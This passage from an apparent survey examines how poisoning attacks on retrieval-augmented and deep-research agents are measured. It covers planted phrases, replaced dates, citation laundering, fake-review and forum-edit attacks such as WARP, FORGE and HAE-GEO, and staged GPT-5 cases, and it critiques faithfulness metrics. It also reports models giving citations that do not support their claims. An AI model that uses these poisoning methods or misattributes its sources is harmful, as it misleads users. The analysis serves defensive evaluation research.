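The percentages cover only runs where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. For random documents, that means 116 citations in 936 runs.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. This figure measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation under the most favourable of three conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A generator may have relied on the document it cited in the first run and still cite another document, in addition or instead, once the phrase is planted there. The test shows that Command R+ often cites a document because of matching words, but it doesn't show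 what produced the original answer.

### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked the question again. The model still named Ledger but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

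They argue that the earlier method lacked a control. A raw rate shows how often the model cites the altered document, but the model might have cited some of those documents without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore run the same prompt without the planted words and subtract:

attributable rate = citation rate with the words planted − citation rate without them

If the planted words go into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim, removing them restores the original prompt exactly. Because the model always took the most probable next token, it would reproduce its original answer, so the control rate is zero by construction. Random passages needed new runs because the researchers had swapped in a passage from another question. Without the planted words, the model cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

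The control matters most when the words go into a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. On NQ, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 runs (84%). The control rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited, so the 84% is not evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the rate was 9 of 69 (13%), with a control rate of zero.

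The main results use retrieved passages that the model had not cited and count only citations attached to the planted claim. The questions came from four datasets. Three (NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID) use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. The experiments covered the base model and three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for final answers that matched a reference answer.

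| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven. Across all three datasets, the rate is 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight.

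None of the agents cited more faithfully than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of three percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The lack of improvement is probably because the training rewards don't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is correct. But the researchers turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, so they can't rule out an effect that appears only when an agent chooses its own documents.

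They also mention a rival interpretation. The models were instructed to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction. This is hard to accept for the cartoon summary, where the planted words don't mention the film, but four words can sometimes contain a whole answer. Nobody has yet checked by hand how many of the flagged cases are like that.

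### Why the two studies found such different rates

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Command R+, 104 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
| Citations | attached to short phrases, can name several documents | exactly one document per sentence |
| Planted words | the phrase the model had cited | four consecutive words from the sentence |
| Answers counted | only those that repeated the phrase | all |
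| Random document, NQ | 12% | 11% |
| Retrieved but uncited document, NQ | 57% | 14% |
| Document cited for something else, NQ | 55% | 13% |

The new control can't explain the gap between 57% and 14%, because it subtracts zero for documents that were retrieved but not cited, so the 14% is also a raw rate.

The choice of which answers to count explains at most part of the gap. In control runs without planted words, 60% to 74% of Qwen's answers repeated the four words. If Khan and Bhuyan had counted only answers that repeated them, and all 52 moved citations on NQ had been in those answers, their rate would have risen from 14% to between 19% and 23%.

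The close agreement on random documents suggests that the rest of the gap involves documents that are already relevant. The citation format is one plausible cause. Command R+ can cite the altered document alongside the original, which Wallat and colleagues count as a positive result, while Qwen has to replace the original citation. The uncited documents in the 57% group were also ones that Command R+ had predicted to be relevant, a prediction Qwen was never asked to make. The models also differ in size and training. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

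### Citations on answers from training

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, change the retrieved passages and check whether the answer changes, whereas the planting test checks the citation. They find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the generator's answer and the passages, replace it with a false value throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the generator now gives the false value, it used the passages, but if it repeats the original, it must have answered from training, since the passages no longer contain that value. This resembles a poisoning attack in which every passage that states the year gives the same false year.

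On questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, the share of answers that models recalled from training instead of taking from the passages ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the recalled answers included a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages. For example, one model correctly answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the researchers had changed the year in the passages to 1866.

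The rates depend heavily on how believable the false value is. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, 4.6% of answers came from training when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the higher rate partly measures good judgement. Leaving the true year elsewhere in the input also inflates the rate. In a first version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, and the model could still read the true year in the titles. Correcting this cut the rate for the same model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

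They then tested whether existing methods could identify the answers from training. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from training above a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Entailment classifiers that checked whether the passages supported the answer averaged 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with its answer when it answers from training, so a support check finds nothing wrong.

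That reasoning holds for ordinary use but not for this experiment. The researchers had removed the true value from the passages, so when an answer came from training, the cited passage never contained the year in the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage contained the value in none of the 35 answers from training and in 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages. A simple string search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The classifiers' failure shows that they miss a changed year in a passage on the right subject, a serious weakness in a tool for judging poisoned answers.

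ContextCite, which scores sources by removing random subsets of them, did no better, at 0.51. The researchers suggest that deleting a passage measures how much it contributes to the probability of an answer, which does not always show where the answer came from. Deleting one passage changes little if others state the same fact, as can happen in leave-one-out tests with several poisoned documents, or if the model learned that fact in training.

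### Position, labels and layout

Even when a generator uses the documents, features unrelated to their content can affect which one it cites. Position is the best-studied example. Without an attack, the reference model in Guo's experiments cited the first document in 6% of its answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. Only about half of its answers had any citation. The three positions held different kinds of document, so these figures alone don't prove that position was the cause. In a further test, rotating the order raised one document's citation rate from 0% to 40%, but every rate in that test is a multiple of ten points, which suggests a very small sample.

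Selvam and Ghosh (2026) show in *CITECHOICE* how much a simple count of citations can exaggerate the effect of a document's position. They let an agent based on GPT-5.4 run its own web searches for everyday questions. It cited 85% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a result list and 43% of those that first appeared fifth. But search engines put better pages first, so the gap could reflect quality as well as position. To separate the two, the researchers chose pairs of documents from the same search that both contained evidence for the same fact. They swapped each pair, left the rest of the recorded search unchanged and had the model write the answer again. The higher position raised a document's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment but did not raise it in a second experiment on fresh data.

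Position mattered more in another experiment. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models, each with exactly two documents in the prompt, and recorded which one the answer cited first. Relevance and position had the largest effects. Formatting made little difference, whereas in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment a page with headings and lists received half a citation more per answer than a prose version of the same page. However, the two experiments measured different outcomes. The agent's answers contained a median of 29 citation markers to six documents, so a document that wasn't cited first could easily be cited later.

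An authorship label can also affect citations, even when the document's text is unchanged. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) told three generators whether a human or a language model had written each document, sometimes falsely. Only one retrieved document contained the answer to each question. All three generators cited that document more reliably when it was labeled as written by a human and the others were labeled as written by a language model.

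In one comparison, humans had written all the documents and only the labels differed. For a Llama 3 model on NQ, 57% of citations named the right document when it was labeled as human-written and the others as machine-written. With the labels reversed, 46% did. The share of correct answers changed much less, from 81% to 78%. Across models and datasets, the labels changed citation quality by 3 to 18 points, and GPT-4 was generally less affected than the two smaller models. An attacker who can edit a document's metadata may therefore be able to change how often a generator cites it without changing its claims.

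Citations also vary from run to run. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical prompts, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a given document changed. A researcher who compares one run with a poisoned document to one run without it will therefore see some citations appear or disappear by chance alone.

### False answers that cite a trusted document

Guo uses the term citation laundering for a false answer that cites a trusted document containing no evidence for that answer. Each question came with three documents, one of them poisoned. The nominal laundering rate is the share of responses that give the false answer and cite the intended trusted document. The causal rate adds the condition that the poisoned document influenced the answer more than any other document did.

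Getting the false answer was much easier than controlling the citation. One kind of poisoned document made the reference model give the false answer to 55% of the questions, but the model cited the intended trusted document in only 13% of its answers, and only 1% of answers did both. Across the experiments, laundering failed most often because the model ignored the poisoned document and answered correctly. In other cases it gave the false answer but cited another document, typically a genuine one that it would have cited anyway. The false answer then still appears beside a reputable source. This is case B, in which a researcher relying on self-report would record no attack.

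The table shows how the main attack worked on six generators, using questions from a dataset that combines text and tables.

| Generator | Cites the trusted document without an attack | Gives the false answer | Gives it and cites the trusted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion (reference model) | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
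| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65% | 91% | 30% |

Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability increases with how readily it cites. The smallest model supports this, since it hardly ever cites and so has little chance to launder a citation. The pattern is weaker among the other five. Gemma has by far the highest laundering rate but a middling baseline, while the larger Qwen3 model has a high baseline but a low laundering rate. The rank correlation across all six models is only 0.43.

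A judge model that compares the cited document with the claim can detect many laundered citations, because the trusted document doesn't contain the false answer. In Guo's test it rejected 11 of 13. But a rejection is weak evidence of an attack, because the judge also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations that were produced without one, often over sentences like "this information is from [S2]" that contain no claim to check.

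The causal rate is harder to interpret. For the main attack on the reference model, the nominal rate is 13%, but it falls to 5% when the poisoned document must also have the most influence on the answer. Yet Guo reports that the poisoned document was the cause in every measured case. Both results come from deleting documents, but they cover different sets of answers and measure influence differently.

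| | "Every measured case" | Causal laundering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 20 per attack that gave the false answer | all that gave the false answer and cited the trusted document |
| Effect measured | drop in the probability of the false answer | change in the probabilities of the whole answer |
| Main attack | not included | 5 of 13 |
| Attack that states the false answer in one sentence | 20 of 20 | 2 of 6 |
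| Attack that gives the model an instruction | 20 of 20 | 8 of 13 |

The main attack's absence from the first set can't fully explain the difference in scores, because the other two attacks also score much lower in the second set. One reason is selection, since answers that cite the trusted document are more likely than others to have used it for something.

The influence measure probably matters more. Suppose a generator writes that a steel bridge across the harbour opened in 1936, taking the description from a trusted document and the year from the poisoned one. Deleting the trusted document changes most of the sentence, so that document may have the most influence by the whole-answer measure. Deleting the poisoned document changes only the year, which is the part the attacker wanted. In 7 of the 13 laundered answers to the main attack, the cited trusted document had the most influence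 on the whole answer. Guo counts these citations as honest, but a reader who follows them won't find the false claim in the cited document.

The 5% is the rate at which a laundered answer also depended on the poisoned document more than on any other, not the rate at which poisoned documents caused the false answers. The claim about every measured case is closer to what a study of attack success needs, because it concerns the false answer itself. It is less surprising than it sounds, because the poisoned document was usually the only one that stated the false answer, so deleting it would nearly always make that answer less likely. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the true rate for each attack could be as low as 83%, and nobody has published the same test for the main attack.

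### What this means for self-reported success

Self-reported success can miss an attack that worked, as in case B, and count one that failed, as in case C. Guo's results are evidence of the first error. The experiments with planted words and changed years are evidence of the second, because the generator kept its original answer but cited an altered passage or one that didn't contain the answer.

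The earlier formula for errors in string matching also applies to self-report. With J for the share of answers that endorse the attacker's claim, c for the share of those that cite the poisoned document, and d for the share of all other answers that cite it, the self-reported rate S is:

S = J × c + (1 − J) × d

The next table applies this to two hypothetical generators and a defence that cuts the true success rate from 60% to 10%. The first generator cites often (c = 80%, d = 40%) and the second rarely (c = 30%, d = 10%).

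| | True success rate | Self-report, ready citer | Self-report, rare citer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 64% | 22% |
| With the defence | 10% | 44% | 12% |

Without the defence, the ready citer's self-reported 64% is close to the true rate only because 12 missed attacks and 16 false successes per hundred trials nearly cancel out. With the defence, false successes outnumber missed attacks, so self-report shows attack success falling by less than a third when it actually falls by five sixths. The rare citer looks much safer than the ready citer by self-report, although both give the attacker's answer equally often. In an extreme case, Guo's smallest model gave the false answer to 48% of the questions, but self-report would have scored it near zero because it almost never cites.

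Both c and d can also change with the poisoned document's position, its metadata and the wording it shares with the question. An attack that places its document higher in the list could gain self-reported successes without influencing the generator's answers any more often. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising the order of the documents. They can also adapt Khan and Bhuyan's control by putting a clean document on the same subject in the same position and recording how often the generator cites it. If it cites the clean document in 25% of answers and the poisoned one in 30%, most of the self-reported successes are not evidence that the attack worked. Because citations vary between identical runs, researchers need to run each prompt several times.

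The counting rule matters most for long answers. An agent that cites six documents in every answer will often cite a poisoned one, perhaps for a harmless detail or to reject it. Counting any citation as a success then comes close to measuring whether the document reached the prompt. A stricter rule counts only citations attached to the sentence that states the attacker's claim. This removes most false successes like case C, but a judge model or human reader must first find that sentence and decide whether it endorses the claim. The stricter rule still misses case B, where the false sentence cites a clean document.

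## What can be measured in deployed search and research systems

To test whether a document affected an answer, researchers need to know what the system retrieved and be able to run it again without that document. For a commercial system, usually only the operator can do this. An outsider who asks ChatGPT or Gemini a question sees the answer and its links, but seldom the pages the model read without citing. An outsider also cannot remove one page and hold everything else fixed, because even if the page disappears from the web, the next search may return different results.

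A system's visible citations may cover nearly all the pages it retrieved or less than half of them. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) logged the retrieved and cited pages for three open-source deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. Over the same 176 questions, STORM cited 4,956 of the 5,007 pages it retrieved (99%), Co-STORM 1,945 of 2,200 (88%) and OmniThink 428 of 1,043 (41%). An outsider can't tell which of these a commercial agent resembles.

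Attacking a commercial system from outside also means publishing false content where real users can find it, which Zhang and colleagues rejected as unethical. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 security studies and found none that tested poisoning from end to end on a commercial product. But *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which journalists invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices.

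Testing with an invented product partly makes up for the missing removal test. Only planted pages describe the product, so a chatbot that recommends it almost certainly got the name from them. The investigation shows that such an attack can work on live systems, but it reports too few answers to estimate a success rate.

### Exposure, citation and mention

Zhang and colleagues used invented products and services in a controlled experiment. Their attack, WARP, adds a short promotion to a page that anyone can edit, such as a Reddit thread. They left the live web alone and placed software between each agent and its search engine, which added the text only when the agent's own searches returned the chosen page. For every run they recorded three events:

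- Return exposure: the agent's search returned the altered page.
- Target citation: the report cites that page.
- Target mention: the report contains the invented name.

The table shows the results of altering one page for each agent and topic by adding about 13 words to its search-result snippet.

| Agent | Exposure | Citation, all runs | Mention, all runs | Citation, given exposure | Mention, given exposure |
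|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |

No report mentioned an invented name without exposure, so the exposure rate times the mention rate given exposure is exactly the overall mention rate (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307 for Co-STORM).

Systems often cite the altered page without mentioning the product. This happened in about half of the Co-STORM runs that cited the page, and in at least a third of such runs for STORM and OmniThink. Co-STORM's 100% citation rate may also overstate how often its finished reports cite the page. Zhang and colleagues define a target citation as one in the report, but they explain the 100% by saying that the altered text always entered the agent's internal knowledge base.

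The length of the added text affected mentions much more than citations. On questions about cancelling a broadband contract, Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed run, whatever the length. It mentioned the invented service in 15% of those runs when the added text was about 8 words long, and in all of them when it was about 21 words long. Measuring only citations would have made the two versions look equally effective.

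Exposure rates can also mislead as a measure of attack success. When the researchers altered every page of a chosen forum instead of a single page, OmniThink's exposure rate rose from 57% to 86%, but its mention rate fell slightly, from 22% to 20%. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM received the altered text in 99 runs, cited it in 97 and mentioned the invented compound in 46. Its mention rate among runs that received the altered text was 46%, close to the 51% in the main experiment. Its mention rate across all runs was only 10%, because its searches returned the altered pages much less often than in the main experiment.

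The agents cited the altered page in 34–61% of all runs and mentioned the product in 22–37%. Given exposure, the mention rate was 38–51%. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this last range as the share of reports that cited the attacker's content, and Luo and colleagues repeat the error in their review.

A mention isn't always an endorsement, because the researchers only searched each report for the invented name. One report called an invented restaurant "highly recommended", while another said only that some customers had turned to an invented cancellation service. Both count as mentions, as would a warning that the product doesn't seem to exist.

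Zhang and colleagues observed OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research but did not attack them. On the same 176 questions, pages from sites such as Reddit and YouTube made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini also cited many of the same pages for several related questions, which suggests that one altered page could reach many users. OpenAI's low figure is harder to interpret because the agent may avoid such pages, or it may read them and cite something else.

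### Why exposure has to be logged first

The WARP figures show that an outsider who uses citations to infer whether an agent saw a page can greatly overestimate an attack's success rate. STORM mentioned the invented product in 37.1% of runs and cited the altered page in 55.2%. If every mention came with a citation, dividing the first figure by the second would give a success rate of 67% "given exposure", but the true rate is 49%. For OmniThink, the same calculation gives 63% instead of 38%. Both estimates are too high because they leave out runs in which the agent received the page and ignored it, which are failures for the attacker.

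Bi and colleagues avoid this by recording everything the agent saw. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, adds 770 poisoned pages about invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages. An agent can search, which returns only titles, addresses and dates, or open a page and read its text. A run counts as exposed only if something the agent saw from a poisoned page contains the relevant brand name. The "fooled rate" is the share of exposed runs in which the final answer presents the brand positively, even as weakly as "worth considering". Unlike WARP's mention rate, it excludes criticism and warnings.

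The poisoned pages come in three levels. The first states the false claim directly, the second embeds it in a plausible guide or review, and the third adds apparent confirmation, such as ratings and certificates, spread over several pages. The table gives the fooled rates for four of the ten models, first with a standard prompt and then with one that warns the agent about unfamiliar brands and unsupported claims.

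| Model | Direct claim | Embedded claim | Apparent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% / 17% | 39% / 20% | 52% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% / 33% | 48% / 49% | 47% / 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% / 11% | 32% / 24% | 36% / 19% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59% / 55% | 64% / 52% | 65% / 47% |

Each model answered 120 questions per condition. Most of the published percentages for direct claims correspond to whole numbers out of 64, so probably only about half of the runs were exposed to poisoned pages. Kimi K3's 38% would then be 24 of 64 exposed runs, or 20% of all 120 if no unexposed run endorsed the brand. The warning also led agents to make 1.8 more searches or page visits per question on average. More searching gives an agent more chances to find both poisoned pages and evidence against them. Without a log of which runs were exposed, a change in what the agents found would look like a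 change in how easily they were fooled.

Neither study's definition of exposure guarantees that the false claim reached the model. In HAE-GEO, a brand name in the title of a search result counts as exposure. In WARP, the agent may cut the altered text returned by the search tool before it reaches the generator. In simpler systems, a reranker can also remove the text before it reaches the generator.

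Bi and colleagues also use the record to find where a run goes wrong. They note whether the agent treats the invented brand as a candidate before its final answer, whether it then finds new evidence from an unpoisoned page, and whether it drops the brand afterwards. The warning raised the share of exposed runs with such independent checking from about 2% to 17% at all three levels. Agents still endorsed the brand more often at the third level (39% of exposed runs) than at the first (29%), so less checking doesn't explain the difference. It is much less certain whether checking leads agents to correct themselves, because with the warning only 23 runs across all ten models first adopted a brand and then checked it, three of them at the third level.

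Measuring these intermediate steps depends on what the agent writes down. The log for GPT-5.6 Sol contained its tool calls and final answers but no text in between, so the researchers could not tell whether it had adopted a brand and later rejected it. They left its recovery score blank because a zero would have treated missing evidence as a bad result.

### Poison that changes the research plan

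A planted page can affect a report without appearing in the prompt that produces the final text. Many research agents run a first search, use the results to decide which questions to investigate, and search again for each one. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with planted documents that support one another and draw the agent towards the attacker's topic. The new questions then retrieve more of the planted documents.

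Deleting a document from the final prompt would miss its effect on the agent's questions, because the agent has already chosen them. To measure that effect, the researcher has to remove the document before the first search and repeat the whole run. The agent may then ask different questions and read different clean pages, so the comparison measures the document's total effect on the research, not how much the generator relied on its text.

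A long report can also contain some of the attacker's claims and reject others, so Pan and colleagues replace success or failure with a score called PRISM. They extract 30 claims from the report, and a judge model decides whether each matches a claim in the planted documents. Each claim has a weight w according to its type, from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic:

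PRISM = (sum of w over matching claims) / (sum of w over all claims)

Suppose a report has 20 factual claims, each with a weight of 4, and 10 framing claims, each with a weight of 8, for a total weight of 160. If five framing claims match the planted documents, the score is 40/160 = 25%. If five factual claims match, the score is 20/160 = 12.5%, even though the number of wrong claims is the same. The weights reflect a judgment about which claims influence readers most, and Pan and colleagues have not calibrated them against real readers.

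With five planted documents competing against real web results, the average score over 25 questions was 26%, ranging from 14% for reports comparing methods to 35% for forecasts. In a test with three planted documents, letting the agent research in more rounds left the score between 13% and 16%, but the attacker's framing became less visible and more of the planted material appeared as plain factual statements. Checking only for the attacker's slogan or overall opinion would have shown an improvement.

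PRISM measures a report's overlap with the planted documents, which isn't the same as their effect on the report. Each planted document starts from an uncontroversial premise that a clean source could also supply. Scoring an unpoisoned report on the same question would show how much overlap to expect without an attack.

Some attacks work without any false statement about the target. Luo and colleagues tested pages that introduce a fictitious standard for comparing products. Across 3,520 sandboxed research runs, these pages made the attacker's target the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. The outcome to measure for such attacks is the ranking, because a search for a particular false claim could miss them.

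### Two staged cases with GPT-5

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per dataset in their controlled tests of MIRAGE and also staged two cases with GPT-5 in its thinking mode. For these cases, they put their documents on a website made to look like a specialist news outlet and added its address to the pool of search results themselves. This let them test how the model evaluated the page without waiting for a search engine to rank it.

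The first question was about US sanctions. The planted page described them as visa refusals under Section 7031(c), whereas the Treasury's page described blocked assets. GPT-5 cited the planted page alongside established sources and included the visa claim in its answer. The second question was about a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters reported five injured passengers, while the planted page reported two injured pedestrians and no injuries on board, citing a nonexistent official press release. GPT-5 identified the conflict but gave more weight to the planted version, partly because the page appeared to cite official sources. It suggested that the earlier reports might be out of date.

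These are best read as case reports. They show that a frontier model of that generation could read a reliable source, identify the disagreement and still repeat an unknown website's claim. In the second case, there is also convincing evidence that the planted page caused the answer, because GPT-5's explanation relied on details found only on that page. The evidence is weaker in the first case because Section 7031(c) is a real provision of US law, which the model could have learned in training. Only a run without the page would show whether the model would have applied the provision to these sanctions anyway.

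The two cases can't show how often such an attack works. Even two successes in two randomly chosen trials would be compatible with a true rate of 16%, and Chen and colleagues chose these two as illustrations. The cases also don't show how often GPT-5 would have found the page by itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that advanced models trust polished content more than reputable sources, but showing this would require many questions, with the same text appearing on both known and unknown sites.

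### Citation behaviour without an attack

Outsiders can still learn a lot from ordinary answers. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten search-enabled models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities. They downloaded the cited pages and had a judge model compare each with the sentence that cited it. In 30.6% of the 761,495 citations they could assess, the sentence distorted the page or made a claim the page didn't contain. The rate was 12% for Claude Haiku and 42% for GPT-5.

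That is a high background rate for anyone who uses citations to detect poisoning. An answer can link to a planted page without repeating the attacker's claim. False sentences can also appear beside reputable links when there has been no attack. Models can also cite different sources for the same answer. On one question about fish oil and vitamin A, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

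Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the distinct pages. Forums and question-and-answer sites often block automated visits, so the sample underrepresents the sites where an attacker could most easily add text. For this reason, the researchers treat their failure rates as lower bounds. That is plausible for their separate measure of unsuitable sources but less obvious for distortion, because a model might report a forum post accurately.

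Two audits of the same behaviour could also report very different error rates if one counts citations and the other counts answers. Claude Sonnet distorted its source in 13% of citations, but it gave almost 13 citations per answer, and 63% of its answers contained at least one such error.

Mochizuki and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, studied who publishes the cited pages. In May 2026 they collected 3,861 answers about the positions of US and Japanese political parties and sorted the cited sources by how hard it would be for an attacker to publish there. The easiest category, which contains social platforms and personally owned websites, supplied 13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations in the US and 17% in Japan, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's. The GPT-5 figure agrees with the near absence of user-generated pages among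 OpenAI Deep Research's citations.

Official party websites supplied 87% of GPT-5's citations in answers about US opposition parties but 10% in answers about the ruling Republicans. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 21% and 1%. An audit limited to questions about the opposition would make both systems look harder to poison.

The study measures only the opportunity for an attack, because nobody planted any content. Mochizuki and colleagues also had to use Brave's search results as an approximation, because the companies don't disclose the results their models receive. Brave returned few official pages for the questions on which Claude and Gemini cited few, and the researchers infer that search shapes citations more than the models' preferences do. Only the companies could test this inference against the actual search results.

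### Why audits of the Pravda network disagree

The best-known audits of live chatbots concern the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder. In March 2025 it reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of responses, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit.

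A later audit found much lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to an article by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites.

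The two headline figures, one in three and 5%, both concern repeated claims, but the audits used different prompts. NewsGuard started from stories that the network was known to promote. One of its prompts, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (The Daily Declaration, 2025), takes the false claim for granted. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which produced no references to Pravda sites, according to their appendix on prompt types. The neutral wording invites a correction, whereas the leading one tests whether the chatbot will challenge the user. Users ask both kinds of question, but nobody knows in what proportion.

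The topics matter at least as much. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, which Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes as searches that return few results from legitimate sources. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 40% of answers on topics with a data void and in 2% of answers on other topics. With v for the share of the audit's questions that fall into a void, the overall rate is:

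rate = v × 40% + (1 − v) × 2%

In an invented example, an audit reports 32% if 80% of its questions are about data voids, and 6% if 10% are. Two careful audits of the same chatbot could therefore differ as much as the published ones. The published audits also covered different chatbots at different times, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole gap.

In deployed systems, repeating a false claim and citing a disinformation site are also separate outcomes. In the second audit, 8% of responses referred to a disinformation site and only 5% repeated disinformation, so at least 3% referred to such a site without repeating disinformation. Some of these may be corrections that link to the false story. A chatbot can also repeat a false claim while citing another page or none.

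Neither count shows that the network was the cause. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the Pravda sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a chatbot may have gotten the claim from its original publisher. A link to a Pravda site is better evidence that the chatbot's search found that site. It doesn't show whether the network's articles were also in the model's training data, which is part of what people fear when they speak of "grooming" language models.

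Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the references reflect gaps in information and not manipulation. Their results count against the idea that the network has widely corrupted chatbots' answers. But gaps and manipulation can both explain the references. Lawfare describes how disinformation exploits data voids, and an attacker who wants to appear in search results has good reason to choose topics that nobody else covers. To distinguish deliberate targeting from luck, researchers would need to know when the false articles appeared, what else was available at the time and whether the network favours such topics.

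### When the citation is the harm

For some attackers, the link itself is the goal. A propaganda site gains visitors and respectability when a chatbot lists it beside established newspapers, and a fraudulent shop gains customers. One Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, so links from a popular chatbot could add noticeably to its audience. Seo and colleagues note from earlier research on users that readers rarely open cited pages to check them, and that citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not they support it.

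The citation rate is then the right outcome measure, and outsiders can observe it directly. An unfaithful citation can do as much harm as a faithful one, because the reader sees the same link either way. Researchers can establish that the link appeared without a removal test, but to attribute it to a particular attack, they still need a comparison without the attack.

The rate should cover all answers to a realistic set of questions, since a reader can't follow a link that never appears. It should also be calculated per answer rather than per citation. Suppose one chatbot gives 20 links per answer and another gives four, and each includes one link to a propaganda site in every tenth answer. Per citation, the first looks five times safer (0.5% against 2.5%), but users of both see a link to the site equally often.

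Researchers also have to decide which links count, and this depends on the harm they are measuring. Every working link counts if the harm is traffic, including one in a paragraph that debunks the site. A measure of borrowed credibility should exclude links that the answer labels as disinformation, so a judge or human reader has to look at the surrounding text. The results also depend on the list of harmful sites, because "Kremlin-linked websites" covers more than the Pravda network and a network can open new domains faster than auditors add them to the list.

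A low citation rate suggests only that this kind of harm is rare. If a chatbot takes a false claim from a propaganda site and attributes it to a newspaper, the site gains no visitors and the audit records no citation, but the reader still believes the claim.
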